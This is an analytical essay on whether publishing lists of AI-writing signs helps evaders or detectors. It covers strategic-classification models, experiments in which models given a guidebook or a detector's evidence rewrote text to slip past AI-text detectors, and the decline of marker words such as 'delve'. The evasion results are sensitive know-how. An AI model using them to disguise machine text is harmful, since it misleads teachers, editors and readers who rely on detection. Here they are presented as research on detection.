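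If evaders start hiding a feature on a published list, detector builders can collect the new text and retrain on whatever differences remain. Unlike a software patch, which fixes a vulnerability, retraining restores accuracy only for a while, because evaders can respond again.

How well the fix spreads depends on the kind of detector. A company that runs its detector on its own servers can update it for every customer at once. Human readers, like the locks, get no such update. A teacher who learned in 2024 that em-dashes indicate AI writing may keep suspecting people who use them after newer models have nearly stopped doing so. An outdated list of features could do more harm when readers rely on it than it did when evaders used it.

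### When a change is worth its cost

Unlike Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, the theory of strategic classification predicts, at least in simple cases, which features on a list will stop working once people know about them. It is about people who alter their features to get a favourable decision, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards because they think it will raise their score.

In the version that Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, use, a person with features u who knows the classifier h picks the new features v that maximise

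Value(h(v)) − Cost(u, v)

The value is 1 if the classifier accepts v and 0 if it doesn't. Changing nothing costs 0. A person therefore makes a change only when it leads to acceptance and costs at most 1.

In an invented example, passing a detector is worth 1 to an evader whose text is 2 units away from what the detector accepts. The detector uses a single feature, which is either easy or hard to change.

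| | Cheap feature | Costly feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of closing the gap of 2 units | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Value of passing minus cost | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| What the evader does after publication | Changes it | Leaves it alone |

Before publication, the evader doesn't know which feature the detector uses and leaves the text as it is. After publication, the feature that is easy to change no longer separates AI text from human text, while the one that is hard to change works as well as before. The evader changes a feature if the effort per unit of change is below 0.5, which is the value of passing divided by the gap between AI and human text.

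Which features an evader changes depends on how much passing is worth. If it is worth 2, as it might be for an admissions essay, the evader comes out 0.4 ahead by changing the harder feature too. The choice also depends on whether the detector combines features. If a text must be right on both to pass, changing both takes effort worth 1.8, so an evader for whom passing is worth 1 changes neither. A feature that is easy to change can therefore stay useful for detection after publication if the detector pairs it with one that is hard to change.

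Liu's structural depth does not reliably measure how hard a feature is to change. Deleting "moreover" is easier than recasting a sentence in the passive, as depth would predict, but parentheses have depth 2 and em-dashes depth 0, and they are equally easy to add or remove. The effort also depends on the tools. If software cuts the effort of changing the harder feature from 0.8 to 0.3 per unit, closing the two-unit gap takes 0.6 and the change becomes worthwhile. For a humanizer that rewrites every sentence anyway, one more grammatical change may take almost no effort. Damage to the text, such as altered names and numbers, is probably the bigger drawback.

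### The price of opacity

A decision-maker who expects people to adjust can move the pass mark. If an evader values passing at 1 and each unit of change takes 0.1 in effort, the evader can move up to 10 units before the effort outweighs the benefit. A detector that relied on this easily changed feature would therefore need a gap of more than 10 units instead of 2. Researchers call a classifier robust if its designer has accounted for such behaviour.

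Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied whether the owner of a robust classifier should also keep it secret. They assume that people will try to work out a secret rule from the results that others got. Let f be the classifier and f̂ people's guess at it, and let err(f, g) be the share of people whom f misjudges after they have adjusted to g. Then

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

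A positive price means that the classifier makes more mistakes when it is secret, so the owner would do better to publish it.

One of their experiments shows how secrecy can backfire. Applicants' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those who score 0 or more deserve to pass. Everyone can raise their score by up to 2 points. The best pass mark is then 2, because every deserving applicant can reach it and no one else can.

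If the mark is secret and everyone guesses 1.9, the deserving applicants who started below 2 end up below the mark and fail. They make up about 48% of the population. If everyone guesses 2.1 instead, only those who started between 0 and 0.1, about 4% of the population, give up. A small error in the guess can therefore cause a large error in the outcome. When Ghalme and colleagues let simulated applicants learn the rule from examples, the price of opacity was about 0.5 with very few examples and levelled off at about 0.3, even though the applicants' guesses were by then nearly right.

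They also give a condition under which the price must be positive. Let E be the people who get a different verdict depending on whether they respond to the real rule or to their guess. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in E passes when the rule is public and fails when it is secret. For the deserving members of E, secrecy creates a mistake. For the undeserving members, it corrects one, and there can't be more of those corrections than the public classifier made mistakes in total. It follows that the price is positive whenever

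share of people in E > 2 × err(f, f)

If the public classifier misjudges 5% of people, for example, secrecy will certainly make things worse once more than 10% of people are in E. Below that level secrecy could help or hurt, and in one of their simulations the price stayed negative no matter how many examples people saw.

They then used 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated how the applicants would respond. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few other results, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. People with few connections on the site were more likely to guess the rule badly. In one simulated case, the classifier would have approved an applicant as she was, but it had turned down all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused the loan.

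### Why other models reach different answers

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, had earlier measured the opposite cost:

price of transparency = designer's error when the rule is public ÷ designer's error when it is secret

In one of their examples, a school wants to use the number of books in a child's home to predict the child's success. The number is a good predictor, but once parents learn that the school uses it, they buy books and it stops being informative.

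The two prices compare publication with different things. Akyol and colleagues assume that people report truthfully when the rule is secret. The designer can't do better than truthful reports, so the ratio can't fall below 1 and publication can't help. Ghalme and colleagues assume that people keep gaming a secret rule but do it badly, so publication could help.

They also differ on what limits manipulation. Ghalme and colleagues assume that every change carries a penalty. Akyol and colleagues include no such penalty. They assume that people want to mislead the designer only so far, as with parents who know that their child would struggle at a top school.

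Later work mostly favors publication, though under its own assumptions. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied a decision-maker who judges people one after another and keeps improving the rule. When the current rule is secret, people respond to an average of past rules, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Even after the decision-maker finds the right rule, people keep adjusting to the old ones until their memory of those fades.

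In other cases the multiplier is the number of starting points from which people can reach the same features. The more there are, the less the decision-maker learns from a mistake, because it is unclear where the person started. These are worst-case results for decision-makers who don't randomise, and they assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly if people knew it.

Ahmadi and colleagues found a similar advantage to openness when the decision-maker picks a classifier at random each time. If people know only the probabilities, the decision-maker can be forced to make extra mistakes, beyond those of the best single classifier, at a steady rate. If people see which classifier was drawn, the rate of extra mistakes can shrink towards zero.

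Publishing a list of features without a detector's weights is a kind of partial disclosure. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) come closest to modelling it in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*. Their decision-maker announces several possible classifiers, one of which is real, and people make a change only if it would get them past every announced classifier. On artificial data, a fully public robust classifier was right 88.4% of the time. Announcing two possibilities raised this to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. However, accuracy was usually highest at a moderate level of ambiguity.

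The effect of secrecy also depends on what the decision-maker hides. Hikri and Rosenfeld show that hiding only the pass mark has the same effect as making changes somewhat harder. In the invented example, a cautious evader who had to allow for a gap of 4 instead of 2 would need 0.4 units of effort to change the easier feature, which would still be worthwhile.

### Which assumptions fit AI text

Complete secrecy is the least realistic assumption for detectors, because many of them score any text the public submits, and evaders can use those scores to learn about an unpublished rule. "Strategic Classification", the 2016 paper that founded the field, says of classifiers in general that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". On this point, Ghalme and colleagues are closer to the truth than Akyol and colleagues.

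But the main reason openness works better in the loan models doesn't apply to AI detection. Creditworthy applicants can benefit from learning the rule and adjusting to it. Human authors are the ones who deserve to pass a detector, but most of them write without one in mind. If a detector's builder moved the pass mark and relied on honest writers to adjust, it would wrongly flag those who didn't, and schools won't accept that many false accusations.

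With a normal pass mark, most texts that pass only when the rule is public would be AI texts. Secrecy would then prevent more mistakes than it causes, so the price of opacity is probably negative. Exceptions include non-native speakers whose plain vocabulary sets off a detector. They could avoid a false accusation if they knew the signs, but only by rewriting honest work to suit the detector.

Two other assumptions fit AI-text detection no better. The decision-maker in Shao and colleagues' model learns the truth after every case, whereas a detector company rarely finds out who wrote a text. The cautious applicants in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model prepare for the worst, but an evader who can see a detector's score beforehand doesn't need to. These models therefore give detector companies a fairly good reason to keep their weights private, but much less reason to object when someone else publishes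 a list of features.

These models all concern a decision-maker who reveals its own rule and learns nothing new about the features by doing so. A detector builder, however, might learn something from an outside researcher's list, which is the benefit Liu claims for it. The list might also include features that no detector uses, and an evader who changed those would waste effort. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors are therefore a better guide to this case than the equations, although they don't give a numerical estimate.

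The people best placed to judge the risk of publishing also have a stake in the answer. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers who benefit from secrecy can be expected to overstate the danger of gaming, because secrecy also hides their errors and biases. It adds that their warnings may still be sound. A detector company that keeps its methods private fits this description, since secrecy makes its false alarms harder for outsiders to explain. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because they earn credit by publishing. Tests that give detectors and evaders the same list of features are better evidence than predictions from companies or researchers.

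## Tests in which writer and detector receive the same list of signs

Russell and colleagues came closest to running such a test. They collected their five expert readers' clues into a guidebook and gave it to a model that wrote articles and to two models that tried to tell AI articles from human ones. The guidebook helped the writing model much more than the detecting models. But the experts' majority vote was still right about every article in the round where the writing model used the guidebook.

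### How the test worked

The 300 articles came in five sets of 60, one per experiment. Each set had 30 short nonfiction articles from American publications such as National Geographic and 30 AI articles with the same titles and subtitles, so readers couldn't separate the two by topic. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the second, GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing in the third, and o1-Pro in the fourth. OpenAI released o1-Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, during the study, so the readers had no experience with it. In the fifth experiment, o1-Pro wrote the articles using the guidebook.

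To make the guidebook, the researchers paid each expert $45 for a list of clues and sorted the answers by hand. Its sections cover vocabulary, grammar, sentence structure, formatting, tone, introductions, conclusions, content, factual accuracy and originality. It is therefore much broader than Liu's list of countable features and more like the guide that Wikipedia's editors maintain.

The writing model got more help than the human readers or the automated detectors. It also received sample articles and further advice, and the researchers kept trying approaches until they found one that could get past the first author. Each expert knew only their own clues and not those of the other four readers. Pangram, GPTZero and the other trained or statistical detectors received none of this information. Their results show how a detector can perform when a writer has a list of signs and the detector's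 builder hasn't responded to it.

### How much detection fell

The table compares results on ordinary and guided o1-Pro articles. Fast-DetectGPT, like Binoculars, relies on how predictable a text is to a language model.

| Detector | Ordinary AI articles caught | Guided AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged, ordinary set | Human articles wrongly flagged, guided set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
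| Majority of five experts | 96.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90.0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| GPTZero | 76.7% | 46.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 86.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Binoculars | 73.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

Each set has 30 AI articles, so the experts' gain of 3.3 percentage points is a single article. If the guidebook had no effect, a difference as large as Pangram's would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. GPTZero's fall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), and the other two falls are far too large to be explained by chance.

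The two sets also contain different articles. Pangram flagged none of the human articles in the ordinary set and two in the guided set, although the guidebook had no effect on what the human journalists wrote. The guided set may have been a bit harder to classify, so the guidebook may not explain all of the drop in AI articles caught.

The third experiment helps show how much of the drop in detection depended on knowing the signs. Paraphrasing GPT-4o's articles with a model that had no guidebook cut Binoculars from 100% to 60% and Fast-DetectGPT from 100% to 57%. Detectors that rely on predictability evidently lose a lot of accuracy from rewording alone. GPTZero and Pangram still caught every paraphrased article, so GPTZero's later fall is better evidence that the guidebook, or the help that came with it, made a difference.

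A version of Pangram trained on the output of humanizers caught 29 of the 30 guided articles, two more than the standard version, but wrongly flagged three human-written ones. These results cover only models and detectors from 2024, and only magazine and newspaper articles.

### Why the expert readers still succeeded

Individual readers did slightly worse on the guided articles, which the majority vote does not show. On average, the five readers caught 79% of the ordinary o1-Pro articles and 74% of the guided ones. They were also less confident in the guided set, where they chose the lowest confidence rating for 15% of their judgments.

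Most of the decline came from one reader, who treated informality as a sign of a human author. This reader caught 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-Pro articles and none of the guided ones, and mentioned formality in 83% of explanations for the guided set. The guidebook lists a formal style as a sign of AI, so a writer who follows it will write informally, the style this reader associated with human authors. Publishing a list of signs does the most harm to readers who rely on a single sign.

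Another reader still caught 90% of the guided articles but wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human ones, compared with two in the previous set. If readers become more suspicious because they expect disguised AI text, they also flag more human work by mistake. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for wrongly flagged articles, usually because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

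A vote of five corrects many individual errors. In the guided set, one reader missed every AI article and another caught them all, so the vote was right whenever at least two of the other three were right. Those three caught 90%, 86.7% and 93.3%. If they made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two of them were right about an AI article is

(0.9 × 0.867 × 0.933) + (0.9 × 0.867 × 0.067) + (0.9 × 0.133 × 0.933) + (0.1 × 0.867 × 0.933) ≈ 0.97

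The vote would then miss about one guided article in 37, so a perfect score on 30 is unsurprising.

Treating the readers as independent is a reasonable approximation because they looked for different things. One noticed that AI articles reuse the same names, with an Emily or a Sarah appearing in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Another judged whether the quotations sounded like real speech, and a third asked whether the details were specific and whether the article had a reason to exist. A writer would have to satisfy most of the readers at once, and a detector gets the same advantage by combining features.

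The guidebook reduced the signs that are easiest to change. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 57% of their correct explanations for ordinary o1-Pro articles and 42% for guided ones. They compensated by using other clues. For example, names in the guided articles were more varied and often belonged to real people, but titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." appeared much more often than in human articles.

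This fits the theory of strategic classification, in which people change the features that are easy to change. A model can leave out the word "testament" as soon as someone tells it to. The guidebook also advises being original, which is much harder for a model to do. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the researchers never gave the writing model one section of the guidebook at a time.

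A small experiment also suggests that readers notice differences that don't show up in simple counts. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned roughly half of them that a detector would scan the result. Judges compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and picked the warned writer's text as human 54% of the time. The two groups' texts did not differ in vocabulary variety, sentence structure or any other feature Tabach measured. But with so few writers, one or two unusually good ones could have produced the whole effect.

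Expert readers aren't a practical replacement for software in most settings. Each reader cost about $2.82 per article and had a week to judge 60 articles. They were also unusually able, since the researchers kept only people who scored at least 90% on the first set. Russell and colleagues did not give the guidebook to the four readers who seldom wrote with chatbots, so nobody knows whether it would have made them good detectors, which is the most important missing test for teachers and editors.

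### What the guidebook did for detecting models

The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1 the guidebook and asked them to judge the articles. The table compares each model with and without the guidebook, when the model gave only a verdict.

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with guidebook | o1 alone | o1 with guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary o1-Pro articles caught | 56.7% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Guided o1-Pro articles caught | 6.7% | 3.3% | 20.0% | 0% |
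| AI articles caught, all five sets | 107 of 150 | 114 of 150 | 95 of 150 | 70 of 150 |
| Human articles wrongly flagged, all five sets | 10 of 150 | 13 of 150 | 8 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

With the guidebook, GPT-4o improved a good deal on ordinary o1-Pro articles, but over all five sets it caught only seven more AI articles and wrongly flagged three more human ones. o1 stopped flagging human articles but missed many more AI ones. The guidebook largely made GPT-4o more likely to call a text AI and o1 less likely to, and it did less to help them tell AI text from human text.

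The guidebook helped GPT-4o most when the model also had to describe the text before giving a verdict. In that setup, the guidebook raised the share of AI articles caught from 42% to 78%, though false positives rose from 2% to about 10%. GPT-4o still caught only one in 30 guided articles.

These results are the clearest case in which publication favors evaders. The detecting model checks for the signs on the list, but the writing model has removed many of them, so the detecting model classifies the text as human-written. The human experts knew the same signs but could also notice things that nobody had written down. A detector that only checks a public list is therefore a poor choice, however good the list is.

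Models have become so much better at detection since then that the 2025 results are a poor guide to what current ones can do. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, who include all three of the guidebook's researchers, tested 72 models without giving them any list of signs (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026). On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was 55% accurate at telling who wrote the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate. On the full collection of over 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, and Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

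The newer models could also explain their verdicts using signs that matched those in earlier research, such as hedged claims and openly stated morals. Their training data probably included published lists of signs, so a guidebook would give them less new information than it gave GPT-4o. But the collection consists largely of human writing and ordinary AI text, so these scores don't measure how well the newer models would do against a writer with a guidebook.

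### When guidance makes AI text easier to spot

A list can also backfire on the writer. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) had four models from 2026 write new introductions to 76 linguistics papers. Each model wrote two introductions per paper, one without guidance and one with a standard account of how such introductions work, in which the author establishes a research territory, finds a gap in it, and fills the gap with the present study.

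The guidance made the introductions from all four models more uniform. The human authors arranged the three stages in 36 ways across the 76 papers. Claude used 24 arrangements without guidance and 11 with it. More than a quarter of the human introductions left out one of the stages, while Claude's guided introductions always included all three.

A student from outside the project then judged 120 introductions, 60 by humans and 60 by Claude. The student had the same account of the stages, plus a summary of how the models differed from human authors. The student correctly identified all 30 guided introductions and 24 of the 30 unguided ones as AI, but also mistook six human introductions for AI. They cited the structure of the argument as a reason for 118 of the 120 verdicts and style for only 15.

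The account describes what an introduction may contain but not how often authors leave parts out, and the models responded by including nearly everything. An evader using Liu's table could easily overcorrect in the same way, because it doesn't give how often each feature appears in human writing either. The test was not a fair contest between evader and detector, since no one had asked the models to pass as human and the reader had more information than they did.

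### A general list against the detector's own evidence

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a general list with something more specific, the evidence that a detector had counted in a particular text. Their detectors start from a language model's internal activity, which a second program breaks down into thousands of separate features. Another model writes a short description of each feature, such as "the word 'thorough'", and the researchers keep only the features whose descriptions predict their behaviour well. The detector then adds up the evidence:

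score = evidence for AI + evidence for a human + a constant

Evidence that a human wrote the text counts as negative. For one peer review that GPT-4o wrote, the evidence for AI was +2.22, the evidence for a human was −0.18, and the constant was −0.51. These add up to about 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability that the review was AI-generated. A user can see which features contributed and where they occur in the text.

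This is useful to someone contesting an accusation, but it may also help an evader. To measure how much it helps evaders, the researchers had a model rewrite 2,500 AI texts from each collection they studied, under four conditions. In the first, the model was only asked to sound more human. In the second, it was given six general rules about AI writing habits, which the researchers wrote without reference to any detector. In the third, it saw the detector's evidence about the text once, and in the fourth, it saw that evidence up to three times as the text changed.

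The table shows how many texts passed as human afterwards, out of those a detector had originally caught. The ranges cover nine cases: three detector designs, each tested on general text and on two collections of peer reviews.

| What the rewriting model received | Caught texts that then passed | Average of the nine cases | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a request to sound human | 0–9% | 2% | 14–24% |
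| Six general rules | 5–31% | 16% | 37–39% |
| The detector's evidence, once | 3–63% | 26% | 6–29% |
| The detector's evidence, up to three times | 20–97% | 58% | 11–38% |

So an evader generally gains more from access to a detector than from a general list of signs, and has to change less of the text. The general rules still got about one in six caught texts past the detectors, on average, but the rewriting model changed more than a third of the words. Humanizer companies are somewhere between these two positions, because they can see detectors' scores but not usually the evidence behind them.

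One detector design was much harder to evade on peer reviews. It spread its evidence over about 150 features per text, and the rewriting model saw only the most important ones. After the model saw this evidence once, fewer than 4% of the reviews the detector had caught got past it, a smaller share than with the general rules. About 20% got past when the model saw the evidence up to three times. When a detector relies on this many features, even an accurate list of its main signs covers too little of what it counts.

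A writer who knows about a feature may still be unable to remove it. The researchers had a model try to edit out one feature at a time and compared the change in the score with the change they expected. Correlations between the two ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only from 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. Many of the common features in general text were ordinary punctuation and the ends of sentences, which an editor can rarely remove without changing the meaning.

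Many of the texts that passed did so narrowly. In one case, most of the AI texts that the detector had previously caught now passed, but the chance that a random AI text scored higher than a random human text fell only from 96% to 82%. The detector's builder could catch some of these texts again by lowering the threshold, but this would also flag more human texts as AI.

These detectors all use a small model with about two billion parameters, and the peer reviews were unusually easy to classify before they were rewritten. The share of words changed is only a rough measure of how much evasion harms a text, because a few edits can introduce a factual error while many can leave the meaning intact. Dugan and colleagues' six rules were much less detailed than the guidebook, so a fuller list might have worked better. Even so, the general rules moderately weakened trained detectors, roughly as happened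 with Pangram and GPTZero.

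## What happened after lists of AI signs were published

Russell and colleagues gave their list of signs to the model whose text was meant to pass as human. Outside the laboratory, people have to hear about a list and care enough to act on it. Two lists have been public long enough to show how people respond. One consists of marker words, such as "delve", that researchers noticed in scientific papers after the release of ChatGPT. The other is a guide that Wikipedia volunteers wrote to help one another find AI text.

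### How researchers found the marker words

In the two years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, some words became far more common in scientific papers with no new topic to explain the change. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked 12 of these words in six databases. In PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, about 20% of papers from 2024 used "underscore" in some form, up from 3.6% in 2022. In Scopus, which covers all fields, the share of papers using "delve" in the title, abstract or keywords grew about 17-fold.

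Researchers call this surplus excess vocabulary and use it to estimate how many authors write with AI. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found hundreds of style words that jumped in 2023 and 2024, according to the literature review in Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. A simple version of the calculation is

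excess = share of abstracts with at least one marker word this year − the same share before ChatGPT

*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies this to engineering abstracts. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of abstracts containing at least one of 66 rare marker words rose by 17.2 percentage points. The share containing at least one of six common ones, such as "enhance" and "utilize", rose by 13.3 points. Averaging the two increases gives an estimate that AI influenced about 15% of the 2024 abstracts.

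Such an estimate can be too low because it misses AI-edited abstracts that contain none of the words. It can also be too high because it counts abstracts whose authors picked up the words from other people's papers.

### The fall of "delve"

In March and April 2024, several groups of researchers published lists of words they attributed to ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of all 1,294,653 papers posted between January 2018 and December 2024 on arXiv, a site for sharing papers before journals publish them. The frequency of "delve", "intricate" and several other marker words began to fall in April 2024, within weeks of the lists' publication.

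Other words on the lists published that spring kept becoming more common. The table compares three of the lists, using citation counts as a rough measure of how many researchers noticed each one.

| Where the list appeared | Words it highlighted | Citations by early 2025 | After April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study of peer reviews at AI conferences | commendable, innovative, meticulous, intricate, notable, versatile | 87 | Fell on average |
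| A study of scientific papers | pivotal, intricate, realm, showcasing | 58 | Fell on average |
| An earlier paper by Geng and Trotta | significant, crucial, effectively, additionally, comprehensive, enhance, capabilities, valuable | 11 | "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising |

Geng and Trotta conclude that authors still use AI but avoid words with a bad reputation. Another group had attributed the decline in those words to GPT-4o, but Geng and Trotta object that the decline began in April 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. An author can replace "delve" in an abstract within seconds, so a quick response is at least plausible.

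They also had GPT-4o mini, a smaller model OpenAI released that July, revise real abstracts. Its revisions still used marker words more often than the originals. When told to avoid four of the words, the model used them less but did not stop. So at least one model released after the decline began still added marker words, and its users would have had to remove the words themselves.

However, the timing argument rules out only GPT-4o. Companies also update their chatbots between major releases, and an update in early 2024 could have contributed. The citation comparison is even weaker. The little-noticed list consists largely of everyday academic words, which few readers would find suspicious even if they had seen the list, as Geng and Trotta acknowledge. None of the lists they compare highlighted "delve", the most notorious marker word, so its reputation must have spread mainly in other ways.

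Journals show a similar split. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) covers articles from a single publisher and reports that many marker words, including "delve", became less common in 2025, while "underscore" kept rising. The decline came a year after the one on arXiv, which may be because peer review and publication take months.

### Whether authors or models dropped the words

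The best evidence for the rival explanation, that newer models stopped producing these words, comes from papers at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) searched the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 for 17 marker words that other researchers had identified in abstracts from many fields.

By 2024, 11 of the 17 words had more than doubled from their average rate in 2021 and 2022, while five ordinary connectives stayed level or declined. Authors submitted the 2024 papers in September 2023, before the lists came out, so the 2024 rates show how people wrote before they had been warned about these words. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23.

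Only six of the 17 words appeared at double their old rate in 2026. Kosch and colleagues also report that seven of the 11 had fallen below their old rate. At most four of the 11 could therefore still be doubled, so at least two of the six must have doubled only after 2024. Some words on the list were becoming better signs of recent writing while others were becoming useless. Two more, "tapestry" and "steadfast", hardly ever appear in CHI papers and never worked as signs of AI writing there.

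Kosch and colleagues doubt that authors removed the words, because only some of the words declined. This is a poor argument, since authors who avoid notorious words would produce the same uneven pattern. The rise of "underscore" is better evidence for their view, because several published lists had included the word. The increase in dashes between words, from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, also supports their view, because magazines had already made the em-dash famous as a sign of AI. The 2026 rate is the highest in the conference's history, but it covers a single year, and a change in how the publisher prepared the papers may have affected it.

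The size of the fall is more informative. The rate at which a word appears in published papers is roughly

published rate = (1 − s) × h + s × k × m

where s is the share of text that models write, h is the rate in human writing, m is the rate in the models' output, and k is the share of the models' uses that authors leave in. Authors who avoid a word lower k. New models that use it less lower m.

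Suppose that models wrote a fifth of the text in both years and that human authors used "delve" at its 2022 rate. AI-written passages would then have contained the word about 2.9 times per 10,000 words in the 2024 papers and about 0.02 times in the 2026 papers, a fall of more than 99%. Even if human authors had stopped using the word by 2026, the fall would be about 90%. If the models had not changed, authors across a conference with 1,703 papers would have had to remove at least nine of every ten uses, and most people don't edit that thoroughly.

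Wary writers therefore probably started the decline in 2024, and newer models completed it. Publishing the lists could have caused both steps, because developers can read them too. *The Last Fingerprint* showed that one model can use far fewer em-dashes than its predecessor. If developers did respond to the lists, evaders benefited without doing anything. But nobody has shown that they did, and if they changed the models for other reasons, "delve" would have stopped being a useful sign even if the lists had never been published.

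### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure m directly by giving the same abstracts to successive versions of a model and counting the marker words in each version's output. To measure k, they could compare earlier and later drafts of the same paper. If authors posted an abstract in February 2024 and deleted "delve" when they revised it in May, a new model would be unlikely to explain the deletion.

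Zamaraeva and colleagues have collected both kinds of data for a newer sign, the phrase "rather than". In papers on language technology, its frequency rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. They had GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models write papers from the same 400 titles and abstracts, and the phrase was even more common in these than in the 2026 papers. They also gathered the first and latest versions of 793 papers from 2026 to see how authors' use of the phrase changes when they revise.

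Reviewers have begun to complain about "rather than", so researchers can track its use from the start. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that models learn to make unnecessary contrasts from training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They expect that if developers suppressed only this phrase, models would make the same contrasts in other words. Lists of words may therefore go out of date before the habits behind them disappear.

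A fall in marker words also doesn't mean that people are using AI less. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, built a mathematical model of an author who chooses how much of the work to give to an AI and how much to clean up afterwards. The author maximises

payoff = quality − penalty if flagged − effort of writing − effort of cleaning up

The writers in this model know exactly which feature the detector flags, as they would if someone had published it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that introducing the detector never makes the flagged feature more common. But it can lead some writers to use AI more.

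A detector could lead an author to use AI if her own prose contains enough of the flagged words to set it off. Without a detector, she writes her own papers, because AI drafts contain even more of these words, which makes them worse to read. Once a detector is in use, she has to clean up whatever she submits. If cleaning up an AI draft isn't much harder than cleaning up her own, the AI draft loses its main disadvantage, and she may switch to it for its better arguments. Raising the penalty doesn't prevent this. The proof shows that such authors are possible, but not how common they are.

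The same researchers looked for words whose use rose and then fell in computer science abstracts on arXiv. For each of nine overlapping three-year periods, they took the 100 words whose frequency had changed most and used a language model to separate style words from topic words. Far more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period. Fashions in academic vocabulary alone therefore don't explain the pattern, though Jagadeesan and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of authors' caution from that of changes in the models.

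### Features that few people watch

While the best-known AI words became less common, less conspicuous features kept changing. Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" continued to decline in abstracts, with no visible change after they publicly reported the decline in April 2024. Readers don't notice when "is" appears slightly less often, so authors have little reason to restore it.

CHI papers contain many changes of this kind. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a paper came from 2021–2023 or 2024–2026 using only 157 function words, such as "of", "while" and "across", which have little to do with a paper's topic. Given one random paper from each period, it would score the later one higher about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they repeated this with a dividing line at 2014, the figure was only 58%.

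Not all of this change comes from AI. Words in CHI papers started getting longer with the 2021 conference, whose papers were submitted more than two years before ChatGPT came out. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021. The conference has since more than doubled in size and brought in many new authors.

The same caution applies to Liu's features. Passives in CHI papers fell by about 12% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, which fits Liu's list, but they have been falling since the late 1980s. Hedges, which grew in Liu's GPT-2 run, barely changed. A teacher who learned from Liu's table that AI text has few passives would suspect a lot of ordinary modern prose.

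A published feature evidently disappears only if it also becomes notorious and people can spot it in a single text. The features in Liu's table are more like "is" and "are" than "delve", since few people could tell whether an essay has half the usual number of relative clauses. Publishing the table is therefore unlikely to change how people write, unless someone turns it into advice or software.

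For the same reason, these features help more with large collections than with individual authors. A drop in "is" is easy to measure across a million abstracts, but one abstract has too few examples to support an accusation. Researchers who study collections can also update their lists. The analysis of engineering abstracts selected marker words separately for 2024 and 2025, and its estimate of AI influence rose from 15% to 27%. Combining the two years' lists added only three rare words to the 66 for 2024, so most of the useful words still worked in 2025.

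### Wikipedia's guide and the plugin that copied it

Wikipedia's editors use signs of AI to decide whether particular articles contain chatbot-written text. In March 2026, English Wikipedia prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for translation and for copyediting one's own work. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group, maintains Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which was already online in August 2025. The guide illustrates each sign with real examples from articles and drafts.

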